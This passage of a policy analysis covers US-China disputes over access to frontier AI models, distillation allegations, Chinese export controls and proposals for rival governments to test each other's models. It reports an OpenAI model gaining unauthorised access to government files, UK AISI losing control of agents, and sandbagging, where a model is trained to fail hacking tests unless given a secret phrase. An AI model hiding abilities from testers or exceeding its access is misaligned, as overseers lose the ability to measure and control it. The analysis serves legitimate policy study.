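The main American objection is that Anthropic could not let China use Mythos for defense without also letting it use the model for attacks. If Mythos finds a flaw in a Chinese bank's software, any American bank that runs the same software has the same flaw, and whoever reads the answer can repair the flaw or exploit it. Anthropic could monitor the queries and block an explicit request to write an attack, but it could not see what a Chinese agency later did with a list of flaws. According to Ámbito, people in the United States worried about attacks on government networks, strategic companies and the financial system.

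Long use of the model would also produce many answers, which a Chinese developer could use to train its own model, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers, including Alibaba's Qwen team, of doing this with Claude's outputs.

These are strong reasons not to let a rival government use the model indefinitely, but weaker reasons to refuse a short test on prepared tasks, which would mainly produce scores. However, a good hacking test requires access to the model with its safeguards off, so the testers would have the attack tool in its strongest form, if only for a few days.

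A refusal can only delay a rival that is building its own models. American officials had estimated for years that their country's best models were about six months ahead of China's. After Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, people in government and industry thought the lead had grown to between nine months and a year. That estimate now looks too long for hacking, given the finding that GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview about five months after Mythos Preview was announced.

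By then Anthropic had moved on to the stronger Mythos 5, so refusing China still preserved some of the American lead. For Mythos Preview, the refusal gained a few months at most, and those months were useful only if American companies used them to fix their software.

### China's complaints over the summer

Anthropic wanted the US government to make such refusals a general policy. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), a critical article in a Chinese state newspaper, summarises a paper in which the company described two possible futures. In the one it preferred, the United States keeps a lead of 12 to 24 months and dominates the writing of AI rules. To achieve this, Washington would tighten controls on chips, restrict Chinese laboratories' access to American models, punish distillation and promote American AI abroad. The newspaper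 did not address the merits of these proposals and objected instead that Anthropic was a technology company, not a think tank specialising in international affairs. This is a poor rebuttal, but Anthropic's paper does explain why Beijing would see the refusal in Singapore as more than caution by one company about one model.

In August Chinese officials were concerned that the United States could use Mythos and similar models as offensive weapons, according to The Business Times. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called China's Communist Party "the most capable threat" among authoritarian governments. Beijing planned no immediate action against Anthropic, but officials were drawing up possible responses, such as sanctioning American developers or adding them to a list of restricted companies, in case Washington acted against Chinese AI companies. Since Anthropic does not operate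 in China, sanctions would have done it little immediate harm, so Beijing had little to bargain with.

On 30 August Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, accused Anthropic of bad behaviour and set conditions for the two governments' planned talks on AI. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the United States would first have to prove that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. The participants would also have to agree on the line between "genuine security threats and mere technological competition".

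Chinese officials often use this account to signal their thinking, but a post on it is not a formal government position. The post is still the clearest public statement of what China wanted. The reported conditions are about how the United States regulates its companies, whereas the think tank's representative in Singapore had asked for a model. China could learn something about the risks of American models from an audit without being able to use one, though it would have to trust the auditors.

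The condition about security threats applies directly to Mythos. Anthropic was right to refuse if the model is a genuine threat in a rival's hands, but China's complaint is much stronger if the company was mainly protecting a technological lead. Beijing was asking for a say in which of these descriptions should count. Both fit to some extent, since Anthropic had evidence that the model was dangerous and had also argued openly for keeping China behind.

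### Who tests models in China

Chinese developers do some of the testing themselves. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. Anthropic did something similar with Project Glasswing, but Z.ai then let everyone download the model. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November.

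The Chinese government is also getting more involved. Officials have discussed with Alibaba and other companies how to limit the risks of their models, and in November the country's economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards for developers. At a round table in May, Chinese legal experts proposed sorting open-source AI by risk. Developers of basic tools would only file a notice, while developers of more advanced ones would face a security review. The most sensitive models would either not be released publicly or be kept inside China. A journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. In August Yuyuantantian proposed a similar system for future models.

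Such a system depends on somebody measuring how capable and dangerous each model is. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the government's draft export rules of October rely partly on published rankings for this, though rankings often disagree because they use different tests. It says the rules accept results from "mainstream" testing organisations in China and abroad, without naming any. Foreign testers could therefore influence which Chinese models face controls. If a high place in a foreign ranking counted, an American test that placed a Chinese model among the world's best might make it harder for Americans to download the next one.

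A Chinese institute that wanted to test American models would have less access to them than CAISI has to Chinese models. It could download OpenAI's gpt-oss and study it freely, but American developers do not release the weights of most of their leading models. The institute would need an account to use those, and Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled companies.

The blocks may not be very effective. Washington accuses Moonshot of secretly distilling Fable, which would have required sending the American model a large number of queries. In its July reply, China's commerce ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. If Washington is right, Chinese testers could presumably reach a public American model in the same way.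 They would see only the version with its safeguards on, and they could hardly publish the results without admitting how they got access. Secret accounts would not have helped with Mythos Preview, because Anthropic never sold it to the public.

### Chinese limits on foreign access

China was meanwhile considering restrictions of its own. By July its commerce ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times that cited three unnamed sources. Two of them said the discussions covered both open and closed models. Officials also talked about treating any leak or theft of secret AI technology as an offence under the national security law. The sources didn't know whether the limits would be adopted or when they would start.

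That month President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, and some observers thought he had decided in favour of publishing weights. Webster (2026) disagreed in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, because Xi had also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster thought the government wanted both and had not yet decided how to balance them.

The commerce and science ministries published draft rules on 16 October. They would add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of export controls, with six banned and 17 requiring a licence. Developers would need a licence to export the weights of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

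- its training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it is among the world's top ten in public evaluations.

The training threshold is ten times the one in the EU's AI Act. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the Chinese threshold, so no released Chinese model was known to have reached it. The size condition matters more now because it covers Kimi K3 and three other models. A developer could avoid it by building a slightly smaller model, but the ranking condition might still cover that model, since it can apply based on a single measure such as usage.

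Foreign testers would be affected differently depending on how they reached a model:

| Way of reaching a Chinese model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Website, app or other online service | Generally outside the controls |
| Weights already published | Outside the controls |
| Weights of a new controlled model, released openly | Licence needed, with automatic approval planned |
| Weights of a new controlled model, licensed to a foreign company | Licence needed |

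*China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports the official explanation that online access is a service rather than a transfer of technology. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, describes the plan for automatic approval and warns that companies cannot rely on it until the final rules are out. The controls were still a proposal in early December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

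One requirement took effect immediately, and since 16 October companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies with the commerce ministry in advance. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for open releases by 22 October, and on 5 November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is well above the size threshold. So far the new regime has not ended testing by download, but the ministry could use it to do so if it does not make approval automatic.

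The draft's limits on exporting hacking tools, listed in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), also weaken China's complaint about Mythos. If an American think tank asked a Chinese company for a tool like Mythos, the company might well have to refuse. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) defended the draft as necessary to protect national security and keep core technology in the country. American officials had given much the same reasons for keeping Mythos from China.

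Testers may lose access to weights even without a ban. Ding and Anderson reported in November that Alibaba had unveiled its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. The company has long had both closed and open models, so the decision may have been commercial. Either way, CAISI would have to test that model through Alibaba's service and lose the advantages of running it on its own servers.

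## Why early access has stayed among allies

As far as is publicly known, Britain is the only country that has tested another country's frontier models before release, and all of those models came from American-owned companies. The table also includes cases where a government got access late, tested a model without asking, or got no access.

| Testing government and model | Developer's country | Before or after release | Level of access | Developer's consent | Home government's attitude | What was published |
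|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and US: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, 2024 | US | Before | Mostly ordinary queries; one helpful-only version | Yes | Took part | Joint technical reports, after launch |
| Britain: OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | US | Before and after | Safeguards off, plus the monitors' reasoning | Yes | No known objection | OpenAI's summary |
| Britain: Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | US | Before | Filters off in some later tests | Yes | No known objection before launch | Some results and an incident report |
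| Britain: Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | US | No access at launch | None | No | Had a say in who got access | Nothing |
| EU: Mythos 5, September 2026 | US | After approved customers had it | Apparently that of a customer | Yes, after almost five months of talks | Its clearance was reportedly needed | Nothing known |
| US: DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai models, 2025–26 | China | After | Weights | Not needed | Let companies publish weights | Detailed reports |
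| US and Britain: Kimi K3, July 2026 | China | After the online launch, before the weights | Probably ordinary queries | None known | No known role | Joint hacking results |
| China: Mythos Preview, April 2026 | US | Refused | None | No | Suspicious of the request | Nothing |

Five explanations fit parts of this record, and each has trouble with at least one case.

### Testing an attack teaches the tester to attack

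To find out whether a model can break into a network, testers have to get it to do the task well, and they record every command. A government that does this successfully gets working attack methods along with a score. It learns less from biology tests, because testers can ask about a harmless virus and a large state already has plenty of biologists.

This fits Anthropic's refusal to let China use Mythos Preview. It may also fit the White House's September request that developers keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* suggests the request could reflect worries about giving foreign governments powerful models too soon.

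Fear of what a foreign tester might learn explains a refusal only if the tester's government might use the knowledge against the developer's country, so this explanation depends on how well the two governments get on. Britain has military and intelligence hackers of its own, yet Anthropic let UK AISI test Mythos Preview in April. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, works on defence and would have been the safer choice if the main fear had been what a tester might learn, but it had to wait until September for Mythos 5.

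### Access can help a rival copy the model

American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale, and a foreign tester would have some of the same opportunity to distill a model it was given.

The most detailed public account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000, or about 1% of the total. Most of the prompts concerned reasoning, programming and software tool use. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers it had already completed, which produces training material for a reasoning model, and to answer politically sensitive questions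 in ways that would pass Chinese censorship.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses and data attached to the requests. In Moonshot's case, that data matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These details make the accusation credible, but Anthropic did not publish the account records outsiders would need to check it.

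OpenAI made a similar complaint to a House committee that month, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. In April, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing data on attempts to copy their models. None of the three Chinese companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

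The claim that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3 is more specific, but the public evidence for it is weaker. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made the claim in July. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that could switch quickly between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*.

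On 8 September three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, repeated the claim in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Their section on Moonshot lists the models it allegedly used and the skills it allegedly copied, but does not explain how the agencies know. The section on DeepSeek wrongly includes Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025. DeepSeek may have used it for a later version, but then the agencies' dates are wrong.

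Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and Kimi K3 had launched on the 15th, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Xian left out the three days in June when Anthropic first offered Fable. More importantly, Moonshot could have used Fable's answers only in the last stage of training, on a nearly finished model. The short interval makes it unlikely that Kimi K3 owes most of its ability to Fable, but some copying remains possible.

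Some evidence also comes from outside the government. Soon after the launch, a screenshot circulated in which Kimi K3 called itself Claude. According to The Insider, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that it did so in a significant share of answers. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, reports an experiment in which prompting Kimi to act as Claude did not change its style or behaviour. The post interprets this to mean that any Claude material in Kimi's training had merged into its single default character.

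A model can also learn to call itself Claude from conversations people have posted online. If Moonshot did train directly on Claude's answers, they may have come from the millions of exchanges Anthropic reported in February, months before it released Fable. Moonshot probably used some of Claude's output, but there is little public evidence that it used Fable's.

The Chinese government rejects the accusations. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, its Ministry of Commerce said in July that they lacked evidence. In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), the ministry called distillation a neutral method and accused Washington of treating a few companies' interests as national security. Experts quoted by Shen said that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, so Moonshot may have broken Anthropic's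 terms of use without stealing intellectual property. That distinction matters little to a company deciding whether to let a Chinese institute test its model, because the company stands to lose the same thing either way.

A hacking test run with a model's safeguards off would give the tester answers that ordinary accounts do not, and those answers could be used to train a competing model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training on another model's answers, may explain why Kimi K3 did poorly at exploiting software flaws. The filters on public American models may block most answers about exploiting flaws, which leaves little to copy.

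Hacking tests also produce a lot of text. Ten attempts at The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network, can use up to a billion tokens, while the American agencies put the six companies' campaigns at billions of tokens. Much of the test's total is text the agent rereads at each step, and material from one network is far less varied than material from millions of different prompts. Records of successful attacks would still be useful to anyone training a model to hack.

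The risk of copying explains why China was refused access better than it explains why Britain was excluded from Mythos 5.1. UK AISI builds no competing product, and nobody has accused it of distilling an American model. Refusing an official tester also does little to protect a model already on sale if copiers can get access through resellers, although this did not apply to Mythos Preview.

### Allies can already share secrets

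Britain and the United States have shared intelligence since the Second World War. Both vet the officials who handle secrets and can prosecute those who leak them. If someone in London sold a login to a model with its safeguards off, the British government would have good reason to investigate, because it wants to keep receiving American intelligence. Neither Anthropic nor the US government could count on the same help from the Chinese government. EU institutions have less experience than Britain of sharing secrets with the United States, which may partly explain why ENISA waited longer for access.

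Australia does not fit this explanation easily. It belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group that also includes Britain, the United States, Canada and New Zealand. In September its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website, Business Standard reported. Australia therefore had arrangements for handling secrets and a strong reason to examine OpenAI's models early, but there is no public sign that it or Canada has tested an American model before release.

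Those arrangements did not keep Britain from losing access in September either. They also do not make testing safe. Vetting screens out disloyal staff, but UK AISI's accident in July came from poor technical controls. A developer worried about accidents would care more about technical controls than about vetting, and a Chinese institute could have good ones.

### What developers gain and what they risk at home

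Developers get free specialist work from UK AISI, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release.

Anthropic had much less to gain from a Chinese test. It doesn't operate in China, so a favourable report from Beijing would have won it few customers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger for the US and the world" (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Giving China access to a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release would also have been very hard to defend at home.

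The companies' dealings with the EU suggest they had some choice, since OpenAI was offering the Commission a model in May while Anthropic was still withholding Mythos. The comparison is imperfect because the models differed and Washington had reportedly blocked some of Anthropic's attempts to share Mythos.

Anthropic was also on bad terms with the administration because it had insisted on extra safeguards for military use of its models. By August officials had banned the federal government from using its technology, and the company was challenging the ban in court, according to The Business Times. It therefore had more reason than OpenAI to avoid another quarrel. Enikos, citing Politico, reported that the White House's request in September forced both companies to choose between withholding models from UK AISI and risking the White House's displeasure.

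Claude 3 is harder to explain this way. Anthropic released the model in early 2024 without a British test, although it had already promised Britain early access and there is no sign that cooperating would have caused it trouble in Washington. Perhaps the institute was still too new to offer much expertise. But outsiders rarely know how a company weighed its gains and risks, so this explanation can fit almost any decision after the fact.

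### Early access as a national asset

In September and October 2026, the American government asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI and then dropped the request. Throughout, Britain remained an American ally, UK AISI still had its specialists, and the risk that Britain would copy a model was no higher than before. This is the best evidence in the table that access depends on the American government's permission, but other things had changed too. The new models were stronger, and UK AISI had lost control of its agents in July. According to The Straits Times, the October decision let developers share models with Britain "without running afoul" of the administration.

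The administration also described American AI as an advantage over all other countries. The Business Times reported that a White House spokesperson said the administration was promoting innovation "to widen the gap between America and the rest of the world". A government with that aim might keep early access for itself even if it fully trusted the foreign tester.

This explanation is less convincing for the earlier years. In 2023 the companies promised Rishi Sunak access, and Washington had no known part in it. Anthropic's 2025 ban on Chinese-controlled companies was also its own policy. Washington's permission also can't explain why developers worked with Britain rather than Japan or Canada, since the American government objected to none of the three.

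The US government excluded Britain only briefly. British findings may have been more useful to it than a few weeks of exclusive access, but neither government has given this as the reason for the reversal.

### Whether alliance is the cause

Early access has stayed with one ally, Britain. Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia all have defence treaties with the United States, but none is known to have tested an American model before release. Singapore has no such treaty but has a capable institute, which led a joint exercise on models already released. It is not known to have had early access either. Neither an alliance nor expertise seems to have been enough on its own. Britain had both, and Sunak had asked the companies for access before most governments had an institute that could have used it.

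The EU's experience supports this conclusion. Most of its members are American allies, and the Commission has far stronger legal powers over developers than Britain does, but in June a Brussels think tank was still urging it to build up its own ability to test how well models can hack. Britain got access earlier without a comparable law. This suggests that expertise and established contacts with the companies mattered more than legal powers, at least before the Commission had tried to use its own.

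We can't tell from Anthropic's refusal in China's case whether a government has to be an ally to get early access, because all five explanations predict that refusal. The request in Singapore also seems to have been to use the model rather than to test its safety. No rival government is known to have proposed a limited test by a competent institute, so we don't know whether an American developer would refuse one.

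Being an ally probably helps most by making the home government's permission easier to get and to regain. After Britain lost access, its AI minister lobbied for a change, and Britain regained access within weeks. Lim and Kok report that in September the American government proposed that it and China notify each other of dangerous AI incidents, but there is no sign that it offered China access to a model. Most likely, UK AISI's expertise made developers willing to work with it, and good relations between the British and American governments usually kept Washington from objecting.

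### Open Chinese models and closed American ones

Many leading Chinese models have open weights, so American testers can study them more deeply than UK AISI is known to have studied any closed American model. According to Just Security, CAISI had published five reports on Chinese open-weight models by August 2026. A Chinese institute can get the weights only of less capable American models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

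Testing a model through hidden accounts would be a poor substitute for proper access. The American security agencies advised companies to subtly change their models' answers when they suspect distillation, so a Chinese institute that tested a model secretly could not be sure that its scores reflected the model's real ability.

China's commerce ministry complained in September about the broad geographic restrictions in American companies' terms of use, and pointed out that American companies could freely use Chinese open-source models. It is right about the imbalance, but Chinese developers had their own reasons to publish weights that American testers can use. Open models help the developers gain users abroad and, according to The Business Times, let Beijing present itself as a champion of widely shared AI. Americans benefit too. The ministry said in July that nearly 200 American start-ups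 had urged Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese models.

The imbalance in published information favours China. Chinese officials can read many test results from American developers and UK AISI, but an American institute that tests a Chinese model usually has few safety results from the developer to compare with its own.

Washington has less reason to trade early access to its own models because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of theirs. American agencies get those models only at release, but as long as Chinese models trail American ones by several months, seeing one a few weeks early would rarely reveal an ability the agencies had not already seen. China would learn much more from early access to an American model. A trade would become more attractive to Washington if Chinese developers caught up or kept more of their best models closed, as Alibaba did with its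 newest flagship.

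## What would let rivals test each other's models

By the end of 2026 the American and Chinese governments were discussing how to test AI models before release, but neither had offered the other a model to test.

### What the two governments have agreed

During a summit in Beijing in May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would draw up best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the two countries held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of a round of trade talks.

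Later that month Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to establish a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' almost identical announcements, which say the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits. Neither quoted passage mentions testing.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the US and Chinese governments expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The Chinese government is not known to have made a matching public commitment.

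Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global rules that might "control or stifle" AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on security risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

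Rival governments could share testing methods without giving each other access to their models. If American officials explained how they check whether a model could help an amateur grow a virus, Chinese officials could run the same check on DeepSeek's models, but they would learn nothing new about Anthropic's. To learn about Anthropic's models, they would need some kind of access, or at least a report they could believe. The possible arrangements range from sharing methods, which reveals very little, to handing a model over to a joint team.

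### Sharing test methods

Two institutes could compare how many attempts they allow a model, what tools they give it and how they check the grading. Much of this is already public, since UK AISI gives away its testing software and CAISI's reports on Chinese models describe its test settings. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covers a discussion at the Brookings Institution in which Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested harder subjects. These included how to test for loss of control, how to test for models that behave differently once they recognise a test, and how to build sandboxes, or isolated test environments, that actually contain a model. Sheehan thought such exchanges could improve safety without either country first accepting binding limits.

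A government could withhold its best testing methods or share a bad one, but the harm would be limited because the other side can try a method on its own models before relying on it. Sharing methods reveals which dangers a government looks for, and perhaps which it overlooks. Governments should still keep the test tasks private.

Each government also needs people who understand the tests and can speak on its behalf. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that China has no specialised central body like the United States' CAISI. Several ministries and agencies share responsibility for AI, and many of the most experienced specialists work at private research institutes, which cannot require a company to show them a model. CAISI has a much smaller budget than UK AISI.

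The American and Chinese institutes could begin by running the same tests on models anyone can download, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and one of DeepSeek's, and comparing their scores. The American, British and Singaporean institutes did something similar with a Meta model in 2024. If the American and Chinese scores for the same model differed widely, the institutes would have to find out why before they could compare results for unreleased models.

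### Each side testing its own models

The two governments could go further and agree on a set of tests. Each would run the tests on its own country's models before release and report the scores to the other. The reports would reveal that a new model exists and roughly how good it is, which companies prefer to keep secret before a launch. A dishonest government could also test a weaker version, leave out the model's best attempts or invent the scores.

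Honest reports can mislead too, as when DeepSeek and CAISI chose different tests for V4 and disagreed about how far it lagged. The governments would therefore have to agree on the tests before either saw any results.

The United States could later check many of the Chinese reports by repeating the tests on published weights, but a Chinese institute could not do this with a closed American model. China would have to accept far more results without checking them, so it might reasonably ask for something in return, such as a limited number of queries to the American model.

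Both governments would also have to get the results from their own companies. Lee and Hedlin write that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and that bills to change this have stalled in Congress. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but does not require them to report those problems to regulators. China's government has broad authority over its companies, but some of its agencies lack the technical skill to judge what the companies tell them.

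### Sealed tests

In a sealed test, the developer and its government do not see the tasks in advance. Suppose American officials write a set of tasks and send it encrypted to a Chinese institute, which sets up the model on computers with no internet connection. The Americans then send the key, and the institute has a day to run the test. That leaves little time to train the model on the tasks or have experts write the answers. A grading program that both sides have inspected marks the answers, so the institute only has to send back the scores. The two countries then swap roles.

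The institute can read the tasks once it has the key, so the officials writing them should leave out anything they do not want the other government to know. They should also assume that Chinese developers will train later models on the tasks, and write new ones for later tests.

The developer could cheat by submitting a weaker model than the one it plans to release, but a second test after the release may expose this. In an example with invented numbers, the Americans write 400 tasks and divide them at random into two sets of 200, so that the sets are about equally hard. The submitted model passes 40% of the first set. After the release, the Americans test the public model on the second set, and it passes 60%.

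The 20-point difference is probably too large to be explained by the second set happening to suit the model better. Each score has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 4.9 points, so the gap is about four standard errors. If the same model had taken both tests under the same conditions, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

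The test would probably miss a smaller swap. With 200 tasks in each set, the gap must be about 10 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Lowering that threshold to five points would take four times as many tasks.

Even a large gap does not prove that the developer cheated, since it may have kept training the model until the launch. A digital fingerprint of the weights would help settle this. It is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one number in the file produces a different code. The developer would hand over the fingerprint before receiving the key to the test. If it later published the weights, anyone could recalculate the code and see whether it matched.

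A matching fingerprint shows that the developer released the model it had registered, but the developer might have run a different model in the test. To check, the Americans could give the original 200 tasks to the downloaded model, which should again pass about 40%. They can reuse the tasks because the match also shows that nobody has trained the model on them since.

The check works much less well for closed American models, because Chinese testers could not calculate the released model's fingerprint without its weights. They would have to test the public service, if they could get an account, and its filters might hide the swap. For example, if the released model could solve 60% of the tasks but the filters blocked a third of its correct answers, it would score 40%, the same as the weaker model the developer had submitted.

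A developer could also make its model underperform in both rounds. It might train the model to fail hacking tasks unless the request contained a secret phrase, so the model would score 40% each time. This danger is realistic, since OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to do badly on a test, could do so without being caught. Testers with the weights might uncover the hidden ability by training the model further, but testers who could only send queries would be much less likely to find it.

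Two tests also cannot account for later improvements. The developer may update the model a month after the second test, or users may build better tools for it. If a company uses a model only internally, outsiders never get a public version to test.

### Queries to a hosted model

Foreign testers could send a limited number of queries to the model on the developer's own computers, instead of relying on the home government to run the tests. American and British testers most likely reached Kimi K3 this way in July, except that Moonshot is not known to have agreed to it.

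A limit on queries would reduce the risk of distillation in some tests. In another invented example, testers who asked 200 short biology questions five times each would get 1,000 answers. At 2,000 tokens per answer, that is two million tokens, far less than in the distillation campaigns that American agencies allege. But ten attempts to hack UK AISI's simulated company network can use 500 times as many tokens as the biology test, so a limit low enough to reassure a developer would rule out the most realistic hacking tests.

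The developer would know which account the foreign testers were using and could secretly give them a weaker model or stricter filters. It would also see their questions. AI companies agreed to keep no logs of British tests, but an American company would find it hard to offer a Chinese institute the same terms, because without logs the company could not tell whether the testers had asked for help with an attack on a real target.

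Testers would need permission from the government as well as the company. The US government showed in June that it can require a licence before any foreigner uses an American model. China's draft export rules generally do not restrict online services, so American testers would face fewer legal obstacles there.

A Chinese proposal might also allow such tests. According to Lee and Hedlin, Z.ai and Concordia have begun developing a framework that sorts models into three zones. Developers could publish "green" models in full, while "red" models would stay unreleased pending a review. For "yellow" models, the developer could release the model in stages, give authorised researchers structured access, or offer it only as an online service while someone evaluated the weights. Foreign testers would then have time to examine a model before anyone could download it, as they did with Kimi K3, and if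 China authorised them, they could work openly with the developer. Lee and Hedlin do not say whether the framework would allow this.

The incident channel should be working before a rival tests any model that can act on the internet. In an article quoted by The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked how Beijing or Washington could assure the other that it was not attacking if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. That assurance would be even harder to give if the agent were an American model that China was testing. UK AISI lost control of agents in its own tests and took six days to tell OpenAI, a delay that would be far too long in a crisis between rivals. The September announcements do not define an "incident". Stephen Wu, an investor who spoke to AFP, said the channel's value would depend on that definition and on who answers at each end.

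### A joint team or a third country

The developer could also bring an encrypted copy of the weights to a secure building in a third country. A joint team, or the host country's testers, would run the model on offline computers that both governments had inspected. With the developer's permission, the testers could train the model further to look for hidden abilities. Only agreed results would leave the building, and the staff would destroy the copy afterwards.

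The developer would reveal little if everything went as planned, but a theft would expose the whole model. In 2023 American companies refused to discuss giving their weights to Britain, an ally. The developer could still submit a weaker model, so the fingerprint and the test after release would be as necessary here as in a sealed test.

The equipment is another obstacle. The test site would need many advanced chips to run a model as large as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and either government might suspect the other of tampering with them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes ways for countries to check how others use large AI computers, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. It cautions that many of these technologies have yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

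Washington and Beijing would both have to trust the host. Britain has the most experience of testing, but Beijing might find it easier to accept Singapore, which depends less on American goodwill. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to agree an international AI pact at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, but few people know what it would contain. He needs American and Chinese approval and will probably avoid any major move at the earlier G20 summit in Miami, according to a Politico report summarised in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. Since Trump opposes global rules but says he wants "joint guardrails" with Xi, a site that the two countries arrange themselves seems more likely than one created by a G20 pact.

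### Biology and loss of control before hacking

Governments have more reason to distrust each other over hacking than over most other subjects. A hacking test can give the tester working attack methods. In November, Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

Biological misuse would be an easier starting point because a terrorist who released a dangerous virus would threaten both countries. A foreign government would also learn less from a biology test than from a hacking test, and the biology test's short questions fit within a limit on queries. Starting there would match the aim of the talks in May, to keep powerful models from non-state groups.

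Tests for biological risks could still expose secrets. A government's questions may show which laboratory steps it considers hardest, and a jailbreak that works on one company's model could help a terrorist if it leaked. The testers could report jailbreaks only to the developer and give the other government an overall score.

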